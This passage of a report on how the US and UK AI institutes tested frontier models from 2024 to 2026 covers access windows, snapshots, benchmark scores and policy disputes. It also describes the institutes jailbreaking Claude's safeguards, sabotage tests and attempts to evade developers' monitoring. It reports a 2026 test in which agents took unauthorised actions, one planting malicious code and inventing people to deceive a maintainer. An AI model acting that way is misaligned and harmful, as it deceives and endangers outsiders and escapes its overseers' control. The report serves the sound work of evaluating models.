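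During the summer, the White House built a second system around CAISI's agreements. According to *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set up classified benchmarks run by the NSA and a period for government review before a model's release. Taking part was voluntary, and NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quoted a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing" under the testing provisions. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these tests, but Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) noted that it had not released the document, the measures it would use or a starting date. The document was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White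 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

That month, Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relayed a POLITICO report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems first, and explained the policy by saying "because they're American companies". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, reported the request alongside White House concern about the cybersecurity risks of more capable models.

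The request helps explain why the UK institute had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September. Anthropic had announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to domestic and foreign partners. Ross Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had twice declined within a month to submit a model to the British, though Stan names only Mythos 5.1.

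The American official also told POLITICO that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the UK institute receiving the original Mythos in April, unless American officials had finished their own review by then.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed the decision and that developers could again give the UK institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters' questions. Washington's request had shown a weakness in having separate agreements. The UK institute had its own arrangements with both companies, but these were voluntary, and Anthropic appears to have gone along with the request while it stood.

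In November, *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, reported that CAISI officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The story gave CAISI yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The companies have also made other voluntary commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on safety practices on 29 September. By early December they had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

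## What the developers handed over and how long the institutes had, from October 2024

Anthropic and OpenAI each gave the institutes an unreleased model in the autumn of 2024. The joint reports and the companies' documents do not give the date of either handover, but they describe the versions the institutes received, and other dates in them set rough limits on how long the tests could have lasted.

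### The Sonnet snapshot

US AISI and UK AISI described the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two ways. In the disclaimer near the front of their report, they wrote that they had tested a "pre-deployment version" and that an updated version might produce different findings. In the section on methods, they identified the subject of the test as the version Anthropic released, which customers could use under the name claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022. (This is the passage that gives the release date as 10 October.)

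Both descriptions can be right if Anthropic released the snapshot with little or no change. In their general account of the test, the institutes mention no missing features or faults in the model, though they mention both for o1. But they do not state that the snapshot and the released model were identical, so their scores may not apply exactly to the model customers got.

Anthropic disclosed even less. Its *Model Card Addendum*, which covers the upgraded Sonnet and a smaller model, confirms that both institutes tested Sonnet before release. It also mentions an independent assessment by METR, a research non-profit that studies whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. It doesn't give access dates for any of the three groups or describe the versions they received.

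It is also unclear whether the snapshot included the upgraded Sonnet's main new feature, "computer use". Anthropic had trained the model to operate a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking the mouse and typing. The institutes' agents worked entirely in text, using a command line, Python, file-editing commands and, for cyber tasks, a program for taking software apart. Anthropic tested computer use itself and concluded that its existing risk evaluations covered the feature adequately.

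### The o1 snapshot

The early version of o1 that OpenAI provided lacked some of the planned mitigations, or protective measures, and had trouble with tools and formatting.

US AISI and UK AISI did not list the missing mitigations. OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1, which covers the model's abilities and risks, describes several kinds. Some change the model itself, such as filtering dangerous material out of its training data or training it to refuse certain requests. Others surround the model, such as software that blocks unsafe use and monitoring that can lead OpenAI to suspend a user. If the snapshot lacked only the surrounding measures, the institutes had much the same model as the public, with fewer barriers. If its safety training was unfinished, the model itself was different.

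Missing mitigations can make it easier to test a model's abilities, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. The UK institute's staff were asking developers for versions without refusal training that autumn. But a test of safeguards would have meant attacking defences that OpenAI had not finished building. That may be why the institutes left safeguards out of the o1 test, though they gave no reason.

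The faults in tool use had no such benefit. An agent can act only by sending commands in a form that the testers' software can read. If the model gets the form wrong, the software can't run the command, and the agent may lose a step or the whole attempt. An automatic score then shows a failure, as if the model had not known what to do. All of the published o1 results come from agents that the institutes had adapted to cope with these faults.

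METR had similar trouble with an earlier checkpoint of o1, a copy of the model saved during its development. According to OpenAI, METR judged that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly, even after it had tailored its software to the model. METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training, so it had to find out by trial and error what the model could handle. It is unknown whether OpenAI told the institutes which formats it had used.

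Some of the weakness may have persisted in later versions. When OpenAI tested a near-final o1 on university-level hacking challenges, it solved 13%, while the older o1-preview solved 25%. OpenAI attributed most of the gap to o1-preview being better at following instructions. A more polished snapshot might therefore have improved the institutes' results less than the list of faults suggests.

### The route of access

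The UK institute accessed both models on their developers' computers, under the no-logging compromise of 2023. TIME listed the o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tests among those the institute ran this way.

How the US institute got access is less well documented, but the joint reports suggest that it also used hosted models. Both reports describe agents that sent text to a model and received text back, and that used an API's tool-calling feature to specify the format of the replies. Staff could also adjust the randomness and maximum length of the replies, much as a paying customer can. The general methods sections mention neither weights nor fine-tuning. OpenAI gave its other outside testers access to o1 through either the API or a "sampling interface", a tool for sending prompts and collecting the answers.

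Hosted access may not have included o1's reasoning. The model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and ChatGPT users saw only a summary. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested whether o1 would covertly pursue its own goals, could not see the full text and had to prompt the model for short accounts of its thinking.

In the Sonnet report, the institutes explained that a model's output usually began with a chain of thought. They omitted this from an otherwise very similar passage on o1. They may have been working without o1's reasoning, as Apollo was, although they did not say so. That would have made the tool faults harder to diagnose, because the reasoning often shows whether a model has misunderstood the task or only the format.

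Both institutes probably tested the same snapshot of each model. They referred to a single pre-release version of Sonnet and to "the version of o1" they had tested, and they described one limited period of access for each model. This evidence is not conclusive, because OpenAI gave its other outside testers snapshots of o1 from different stages of development, so several were in use that autumn, and the o1 report does not identify which one the institutes had.

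The start dates are also missing, so one institute may have begun before the other. If the UK institute received a later, less faulty snapshot, for example, its agents might have done better for that reason alone.

### From trial runs to full runs

The institutes followed almost the same procedure for both models, up to the end of the first full run:

| Step | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
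| 1 | Trial runs on the development set, with manual review | Trial runs on the development set, with manual review |
| 2 | Changes to prompts and test environments | Changes to prompts and test environments |
| 3 | Full run | Full run |
| 4 | Review, correction of a few faulty tasks, report on findings | Further work on the development set, because faults remained |
| 5 | None | Second full run, review, report on findings |

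The AI Security Institute kept the development set separate from the tasks it used for scoring. Its reason was that if staff tuned an agent on the scoring tasks, the agent would suit those tasks unusually well, and the score would overstate what the model could do elsewhere.

With o1, staff went back to the development set to repair the agents instead of repairing them directly on the tasks that had gone wrong. This was slower, but it kept the second full run a fair test.

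The two tests were more alike than they look in the table. British staff also had to correct their cyber tests after a full run with Sonnet. Those faults were in the institute's own tools and prompts, so staff could remove them completely. The trouble with o1 came from the model, and staff could only reduce how often it occurred.

Before a model arrived, the UK institute's staff wrote down their methods, their scoring rules and the headline claims they expected to make, and had these reviewed. The institute compared this to preregistration, the practice of publishing a research plan before collecting data. The plan covered how staff would tune the agents but not the final prompts and settings, which they could work out only once they had the model. A short access period therefore mainly reduced the time for trial runs and repairs, which had to wait for the model.

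### How long the institutes had

The institutes wrote only that they had "a limited period of access" to each model. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a summary for general readers, uses almost the same words.

Other dates allow an estimate of the longest window each institute could have had:

| Test | Earliest likely start | Release | Longest window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
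| Sonnet, US institute | 29 August 2024, when NIST announced the access agreements | 22 October | 54 days |
| Sonnet, UK institute | Unknown | 22 October | Unknown |
| o1, both institutes | 1 October 2024, the earliest date on which OpenAI's other outside testers could have had snapshots | 5 December | 65 days |

These limits are not firm. The first assumes that Anthropic waited for the American agreement before sharing the model. But developers did not need a government agreement to let outsiders test their models. OpenAI gave outside testers snapshots of its first o1 models from early August 2024, before NIST had announced any agreement. The British test of Sonnet has no comparable limit because the UK institute had tested an Anthropic model as early as June.

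OpenAI wrote that its outside testers had access to o1 from October to early December. It mentioned the institutes separately and gave no dates for them, so they may have started earlier or later than the other testers. The institutes already had a research version of o1-preview by September, which gave them some practice with the series.

The actual windows were probably a good deal shorter. The institutes had to give the developers their initial findings before each release, and they listed writing those findings among their activities during the access period, so some of that time went on review and drafting.

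On 24 October 2024, two days after Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet, the UK institute wrote in *Early lessons* that delivering rigorous tests "to tight timelines, particularly pre-deployment" was a "key challenge". It did not name a model or give a number of days. Its quickest tests took one to two weeks. If they turned up something surprising, staff would follow with a more manual round of about the same length and then, in serious cases, with several weeks of work by experts.

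A window of 54 days would have been long enough for the first two rounds and perhaps the third, while two weeks would have been enough for little more than the first. The published tests involved manual review and a lot of tuning, and o1 required two full runs, so the institutes probably could not have managed with much less than two weeks, though a more precise estimate would be a guess.

The closest comparison is METR, which reportedly had about ten days with a model from the o1 series. That was not enough time to eliminate the spurious failures.

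### Why a short window makes a model look weaker

A model's score depends partly on the software around it, and it takes time to find out what suits a new model. When METR tested o1 with a simple setup, o1 appeared to do worse than a model that was already public. METR then adapted the setup, in part by having the software choose from six possible actions at each step. With those changes, o1 beat the best public model and performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task. The comparison somewhat favored o1, because the public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was still using the simple setup. But METR tested the same o1 checkpoint throughout, and a tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported a much weaker model.

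Suppose a model fails 60 of 100 attempts, and 70% of those failures (42) are spurious. If the testers had time to fix the faults, and the model then succeeded in half of those 42 cases, its success rate would rise from 40% to 61%. All the numbers except the 70% are invented, but the example shows why testers may learn more from another week of repairs than from another set of tasks.

The error bars in the joint reports show roughly how much a score might change with a different selection of tasks. US AISI and UK AISI cautioned that the error bars do not show how much it might change with a different agent. A score can therefore be far too low even when its error bar is narrow.

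Money also limited the tests. The institutes spent much less on running each model than they would have paid a person to do the same tasks, and they acknowledged that the results might therefore understate what the models could do. An attacker with a larger budget could let an agent work longer or try more often.

Later British research supports that concern. *Updates on AISI's work*, UK AISI's list of its publications, summarises a 2026 study of the limits that standard tests place on an agent's computing power. Raising the limit changed the models' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. The institute had already found, with the security company Irregular, that larger computing budgets led to higher success rates on cyber tasks. Neither study examined how many days testers had, but a short period of access leaves less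 time for long attempts.

A short test can make safeguards look stronger than they are. US AISI and UK AISI expected real users of Sonnet to find ways around its safeguards beyond those in the report.

If an agent completes a dangerous task during a short test, the model can do it, and more time would not change that. But if the agent fails, the testers may only have run out of time, so the failure is weak evidence that the model is harmless.

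In the Sonnet report, the institutes announced plans for longer tests after release, as far as their agreements with the companies allowed. The corresponding passage of the o1 report includes no such plan. Testing after release gives the institutes enough time, but by then the public already has the model.

### Handover in 2025 and 2026

By September 2025, at least one developer was sharing considerably more. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, wrote that Anthropic had by then described giving government researchers its systems at several stages of development, in non-public configurations. The researchers also received internal security information, early versions of safeguards and data from classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. Their findings led Anthropic to change some of its defences. This access was close to what the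 UK institute had asked for in October 2024, and it let testers influence a system while its developer was still building it.

UK AISI also began to test for different things. In November 2025, it published results for a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, tested as part of what it called an ongoing collaboration with Anthropic. Staff placed the model in simulated scenarios as a research assistant inside an AI company and checked whether it would sabotage safety work. They also tested two released Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5.

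The terms of access still varied between developers. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that they could read the full chain of thought of the Anthropic models but not GPT-5's. This difference is serious in a test for sabotage, because a model's reasoning may show whether it did damage deliberately or by accident. It also makes the two companies' models harder to compare.

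In April 2026, UK AISI published sabotage tests of pre-release snapshots of two more Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. It had expanded and improved its tests since November, and also ran them on two other recent Claude models. Having tests ready before a snapshot arrives saves time, because staff can start with familiar tasks and use the rest of the window to study what is peculiar to the new model. Also in 2026, the institute released optstop, a tool that ends a test once its estimate is precise enough and uses the remaining computing power where results are still uncertain.

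CEPA also listed Microsoft among the companies that shared their most advanced models with the institute before release in 2026. In July, the institute described attempts to get past AI companies' internal monitoring systems, so some developers were by then giving it access to parts of their defences as well as their models.

Deeper access also brought new risks. During a cyber test in the summer of 2026, the institute deliberately connected its agents to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. According to Ticong, staff recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

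In 2024, the main worry about handovers was that a company might spy on the tests or lose its secrets. The Mythos 5 incident showed that a test could also endanger outsiders. Anthropic paused some of its external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. On 1 October, the institute announced changes to the security of its own testing systems.

By then the UK institute had missed the handover of Mythos 5.1. Ticong pointed out that Mythos 5.1 uses the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.1, which was generally available. The institute could therefore study the model after release, but only in the version that blocks the most sensitive cybersecurity and biology work, a poor substitute for testing what the model can do without those blocks. The institute had also lost the chance to report weaknesses before the launch. It was unclear whether Anthropic would provide the unblocked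 version later.

On 28 September, the institute published a test of whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The institute's list of publications does not show whether OpenAI provided the model before release.

After the White House dropped its request that companies withhold new models, the British government announced on 12 October that the institute would continue to test them before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" of this (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The announcement did not set a minimum testing period or a standard for what a developer must hand over.

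## Which institute tested what, from October 2024

The two institutes divided the work mostly by test set. Both tested the model in most risk domains, but each used its own set of tasks.

| Risk domain | US institute | UK institute | Models tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 1,166 questions from a public benchmark, LAB-Bench | Tests with unpublished findings | Upgraded Sonnet, o1 |
| Cyber | 40 public challenges from Cybench | 47 challenges, 32 of them private | Upgraded Sonnet, o1 |
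| Software and AI development | Nine tasks from a public benchmark, MLAgentBench | 14 groups of tasks for Sonnet, 17 for o1 | Upgraded Sonnet, o1 |
| Safeguards | Harmful requests from a public dataset, HarmBench | HarmBench and three other datasets | Upgraded Sonnet only |

The US institute adapted benchmarks that outside researchers had published, while the UK institute relied more on its own tasks. The UK institute's head start of several months probably explains much of the difference. According to US AISI and UK AISI, just over half of the task groups in the UK institute's software tests came from METR. Several of the rest came from public collections, so NIST's description of these tests as "privately developed" is only partly right.

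### Biology

Only the American biology results are public. In both joint reports, the UK institute said it was not publishing its findings "at this time", and outsiders do not know which tests produced them.

LAB-Bench consists of multiple-choice questions about practical research, and biologists with PhD-level training had already answered them for comparison. The US institute used five of its eight question sets:

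- DNA and protein sequences (600 questions)
- tables in research papers (244)
- figures in research papers (181)
- laboratory protocols (108)
- molecular cloning (33)

The human experts could use outside tools on the sequence and cloning questions, so the institute gave the models a Python tool with biology software. The institute made the models answer every question, but some experts had declined to answer some. For each question an expert declined, it gave them the expected score from a random guess, which is a quarter of a mark when there are four options.

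With tools, the upgraded Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on sequences, about as well on tables, and significantly worse on the other three sets. The tools made a clear difference on sequences but had no clear effect on cloning.

US AISI and UK AISI found much the same pattern for o1, except that it only came close to matching the experts on sequence questions. On the 33 cloning questions, o1 matched the experts when staff ran each question 20 times and took the most common answer. Staff did not try this on the 600 sequence questions because of the cost.

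For o1, the institute also tested whether models were getting multiple-choice questions right by ruling out the wrong options. Staff rewrote five groups of 40 sequence questions so that the model had to supply the answer itself. Scores generally fell in four of the five groups, partly because the marking was strict. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379.

Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the o1 biology tests, according to NIST. The published tests covered ordinary laboratory skills but not knowledge specific to biological weapons. It is unknown whether the British tests covered that knowledge.

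### Cyber

Both institutes used capture-the-flag challenges to test cyber capabilities. The US institute took its challenges from four professional-level competitions. The UK institute took 15 from another competition, and specialists inside and outside the institute wrote the other 32.

The UK institute rated its tasks by the skill a person would need to solve them. Most were at the level of a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer who knows little or nothing about cybersecurity, or a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. Few needed the skills of an experienced practitioner, and none needed those of a state-backed team.

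The UK institute's cyber tasks covered a wider range of skills than the US institute's. The UK institute divided cyber work into nine areas and assessed six, including network operations and planning an attack. By that classification, the US tasks mainly tested two areas, finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them.

These were the main scores, all of them Pass@10:

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
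| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, all 40 tasks | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK, technical non-expert | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK, apprentice | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |

The two institutes' results for Sonnet seem to conflict. The upgraded model was 2.5 percentage points behind the best reference model on the US institute's tasks, but 7 points ahead on the UK institute's apprentice tasks.

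The upgraded Sonnet trailed the best reference model by one task in the American tests and led by one in the British tests. It solved 13 of the 40 American tasks, each worth 2.5 points, while the best reference model solved 14. On the 14 British apprentice tasks, each worth about seven points, it solved five and the best reference model solved four.

Neither gap is large enough to mean much. By the formula the institutes used for their error bars, the standard error of Sonnet's score is about seven percentage points on the American tasks and 13 on the British ones. The American gap also reversed when US staff reran both Sonnet models on the same 40 tasks for the o1 report, with the upgraded version solving 14 and the older one 13.

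The institutes also compared the upgraded Sonnet with different sets of models. In its cyber tests, the US institute used the older Sonnet, o1-preview and GPT-4o. Its task-by-task results imply that the older Sonnet and o1-preview tied for best, solving 14 tasks each. The UK institute used only the older Sonnet and GPT-4o, so its results do not show whether the upgraded Sonnet was better than o1-preview at the UK tasks.

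US AISI and UK AISI published two different apprentice scores for o1, so the correct figure is uncertain. Their list of main findings gives 46%, the same as the best reference model, the upgraded Sonnet. Their detailed results give 36%, as does NIST's summary for general readers.

The task counts don't show for certain whether o1's score was 36% or 46%. The detailed results refer to 13 apprentice tasks, and six out of 13 is 46%. No whole number of tasks out of 13 gives 36%, since five would be 38%. But 36% would fit five out of 14, the number of tasks in the Sonnet test. It is also o1's score on the apprentice tasks in finding vulnerabilities, so someone may have copied the wrong number. On either figure, o1 did not beat the upgraded Sonnet at the apprentice level.

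The o1 model solved 18 of the American challenges, four more than any reference model, but scored 11 points below the upgraded Sonnet on the easier British tasks. The choice of tasks probably explains part of this difference. Together, the reference models had solved 15 of those 18 American challenges, and the other three were all in cryptography. In the British tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, o1 solved nothing that the other models could not. The snapshot's trouble with tools may also have lowered its scores more on some tasks than on others.

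#### Reviews by specialists

An agent that almost succeeded gets the same flag-based score as one that never understood the task, so both institutes had people look more closely at some of the attempts.

For o1, the US institute brought in specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They and the institute's own cyber staff read transcripts of o1 and the reference models attempting the Cybench tasks. They gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the tasks were, and on what the models' strengths and limitations might mean for real operations. The US and UK institutes did not publish those opinions separately, so it is hard to tell how much they influenced the conclusions.

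The UK institute manually probed the upgraded Sonnet on three tasks it had failed. Staff gave the agent hints or corrected its steps to find out how much help it needed, but it still failed all three. In an apprentice-level network task, for example, it found every device and made a correct plan but could not carry it out. The institute did not report similar work on o1, and wrote that it would have learned more if it had had more time for manual probing.

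#### How the cyber tests have changed

The 2024 scores are now outdated. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government press release, reported that models completed around 50% of apprentice-level tasks in 2025, up from under 9% in 2023. It also reported that a model had completed an expert-level task for the first time.

By spring 2026, the UK institute's suite had grown to 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The expanded suite was still becoming too easy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had success rates near 100% on the suite's longest tasks.

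### Software and AI development

The US institute focused on machine learning. One MLAgentBench task was to train a model to identify sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% means no improvement on a simple starting point, and 100% means matching the best human result.

The UK institute used 14 "task families", each containing variants of one kind of task. They covered software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning, which included looking things up and interpreting data. Each task would take a human expert between five minutes and 20 hours.

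| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, machine learning | 57% | 46% or 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK, software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK, machine learning | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| UK, general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The large gap between the two machine-learning rows can't be read as a direct comparison, because the institutes used different tasks and scored them differently. The US institute gave partial credit, while the UK institute counted an attempt as a success only if it scored above 80%. An attempt that scored 57% would therefore count as 57% in the US average and as zero in the UK average.

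Some of the American figures need correcting. In their main findings on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI reported 48% for the best reference model, but the task-by-task results average 46%. For o1, they described nine tasks, but the detailed results omit the one on predicting house prices, and the published averages match the other eight.

The US institute had also changed the rules for o1, allowing more messages per attempt but at most two hours of running its tools. An attempt in the Sonnet test could last up to ten hours. Under the new rules, the upgraded Sonnet's average fell from 57% to 49% and the older Sonnet's from 46% to 30%. The upgraded Sonnet's original 57% is therefore not directly comparable with o1's 48%.

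The upgraded Sonnet's lead in the UK institute's general-reasoning tests depended on the choice of reference models. In the Sonnet test, which left out o1-preview, it led GPT-4o by 12 points. The o1 test included o1-preview, and on the six general-reasoning families that appeared in both reports, o1-preview and the upgraded Sonnet each averaged about 50%.

The UK institute had problems with its data too. In the Sonnet test, staff did not run some tasks the intended number of times, and they may have recorded some technical faults as failures by the agent. They believed they had fixed most of these problems.

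For o1, the institute added three task families but still gave the total as 14. The biggest gap between o1 and the upgraded Sonnet was in Bugged Tools, a task family where the agent has to work with software tools that may be faulty. Sonnet succeeded in 72% of attempts and o1 in 24%. The older o1-preview succeeded in 73%, so o1's low score probably reflects the tested snapshot's difficulty with tools rather than a general weakness in the o1 series.

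### Safeguards

The institutes' tests overlapped most in safeguards, which they tested only on Sonnet. Both took harmful requests from HarmBench and chose the same three categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and illegal activities. The UK institute also used three other datasets:

- Criminal Activity, a private set of 115 requests that it wrote in consultation with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. It used 46 of them.
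- AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents that it had developed with the company Gray Swan AI.
- GPQA, a public set of difficult but harmless science questions, which it used to check whether a jailbreak made the model less capable.

The UK institute recorded only whether the model had complied with each HarmBench request, while the US institute rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Both used an AI model to mark the answers and had people check its work. The US institute's AI marker gave the same rating as staff on 32 of 50 sample answers and was within one point on 47.

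That marker was a non-public version of the upgraded Sonnet without the usual refusals. The US institute chose it because an ordinary model might have refused to mark the most harmful answers. So the institute had at least some access to a "helpful only" model, the kind British staff were asking developers for that autumn.

Both institutes got past the safeguards. The US institute found that the model would comply with most harmful requests in every category it tested. The UK institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person from getting harmful answers. Both added that this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems.

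Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the jailbreaks that the US institute used came from the UK institute. But the two teams used different marking methods and still reached the same conclusion, so a quirk in either method is unlikely to explain the result.

### What the institutes shared

Both institutes used Inspect, a platform for testing AI models. The UK institute had built it and made it open source by May 2024. US staff converted Cybench and MLAgentBench to run on it.

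Donelan had anticipated this kind of help. When the sharing agreement was announced, she told TIME that it would let the Americans "lean on us a little bit" while they were setting up their institute.

The institutes' agents also worked in the same step-by-step loop, with a similar choice of tools. Both institutes used the same setting for the randomness of a model's answers unless a test needed a different one.

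Each institute decided how much to tell the agent. In the cyber tests, the UK institute told it as little as possible, sometimes only where to look for the flag. In the machine learning tests, the US institute expanded the original instructions so that agents would waste less time working out what to do.

The institutes described their joint discussions in a single sentence, which appears in both reports. They wrote that each ran independent tests while they worked together "to inform and improve methodology and interpretation of findings". They did not publish how often they met or whether either changed a test at the other's suggestion. The exchange of jailbreaks is the clearest example of one institute using the other's work on these models.

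Shared tools save time because both teams can use a fix that either one makes. They also make the two sets of results less independent. If the shared agent design suits a model badly, both institutes will underestimate the model's abilities, and their agreement will look like confirmation. This was a risk with o1, because both institutes had to adapt their agents to the same faults.

### Specialisation or overlap

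In autumn 2024, both institutes covered most subjects but ran different tests. This was a compromise between giving each subject to one institute and having both run the same tests and compare the results. Donelan seemed to have a clearer split in mind when she spoke of "dividing and conquering" in April 2024.

The best argument for specialising is that the institutes had little time and left a lot untested. Neither ran automated tests of social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) or of knowledge about attacks on critical infrastructure. If one institute had done all the other cyber work, its partner might have had time for these tests. With specialisation, each institute would also have needed to tune fewer agents to a new model.

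Expertise is another reason to specialise. CEPA pointed out that different AI risks require different knowledge, which is why groups such as METR and Apollo Research focus on particular risks. The US institute could call on the NSA and CISA for cybersecurity expertise, so it would be wasteful for a second team to build the same knowledge from scratch.

But the 2024 results also show the value of overlapping tests. OpenAI's o1 looked like a clear advance on earlier models in the American cyber tests, but slightly worse than the upgraded Sonnet in the British ones. Together, the results showed that o1's advantage depended heavily on the kind of task.

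Overlapping tests also help prevent gaps in the public reports. The UK institute published no biology findings, so the joint reports would have contained nothing on biology if it had been the only one testing it.

The same applies if an institute loses access to a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute's way of working, which depends on access before release, "has been under threat". If the institutes had divided the subjects strictly, the British share might have gone untested when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

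However, this kind of overlap is a weak check on accuracy, because when two institutes use different tasks, reference models and scoring methods, any of these could cause a disagreement. The institutes could not tell from the published cyber scores how much of their disagreement over o1 came from the tasks and how much from the agents.

I think the institutes should have added a small set of common tasks to their separate tests, which would have taken little extra work. If both had run the same ten cyber challenges, for example, and their scores had differed by much more than chance would explain, the tasks could not have been the cause, and staff could have looked for a fault in an agent or a difference in access. The institutes came closest to this with HarmBench, but they marked the answers differently.

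### Who tested what in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes, which had by then been renamed. OpenAI said the institutes divided the work by subject, while Anthropic said both tested the same thing.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US institute looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and use websites for its user. The institute used early access to learn how the system worked, then tested the released version. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was working on and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

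The UK institute tested safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The testing began in May 2025 and continued through both releases that summer. Institute staff would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the staff would try again, with meetings roughly once a week. OpenAI gave them versions of its models with some protections removed and let them read the reasoning of the models that monitored users' requests.

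The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. CEPA later wrote that all of the vulnerabilities would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before releasing GPT-5. OpenAI said only that some of the reports led to changes in the product, in how it enforced its policies or in the training of its monitoring systems.

The split applied only to these particular projects. OpenAI also said that the US institute had been evaluating its models in chemistry and biology, as well as cyber, for more than a year. OpenAI did not explain who had chosen the split. Each project matched the expertise of the team that carried it out.

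Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described much more overlap. Each institute tested several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, the company's defence against jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The institutes worked under separate agreements with the company.

Anthropic listed several weaknesses that the testers found, one of which led it to restructure its safeguards. But it credited the discoveries only to "government red-teamers" or to the two teams together, so readers cannot tell whether both institutes found the same problems. That information would be the best evidence on whether the second team was worth having.

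The institutes added little to these accounts. CAISI (2025) said its work with the two companies had been "completed in partnership with" the UK institute. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* called the collaboration successful and referred readers to the companies for details. Both statements fit Anthropic's account better than OpenAI's, which describes two separate projects.

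The companies' accounts are the better evidence of who did what because they are more specific. They are less reliable on how well the work went, since both companies had an interest in showing they had dealt with the problems.

By July 2026, the institutes were presenting some results under both names. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test of a Chinese model, attributes the main cyber findings to "UK AISI / CAISI" rather than giving separate American and British scores as the 2024 reports did.

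## Joint tests of models that anyone could obtain, from October 2024

When a developer publishes a model's weights, an institute can test the model without an access agreement. The developer sets no deadline, and staff at different institutes can share the model's answers without first checking a contract. They can also ask the same model the same questions and compare scores, which the US and UK institutes barely did with the upgraded Sonnet and o1. In their sharing agreement of April 2024, the two institutes had promised at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model.

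These tests usually come too late to influence the release. The UK institute explained in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and that its developer cannot recall the copies.

### The Llama 3.1 exercise

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network, a group of government bodies, held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 November, the day after the Sonnet report came out. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise as a "proof-of-concept" for international testing. The exercise was the kind of test promised in the April agreement, though the network did not mention that agreement.

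The institutes chose three public benchmarks:

- GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems
- SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up
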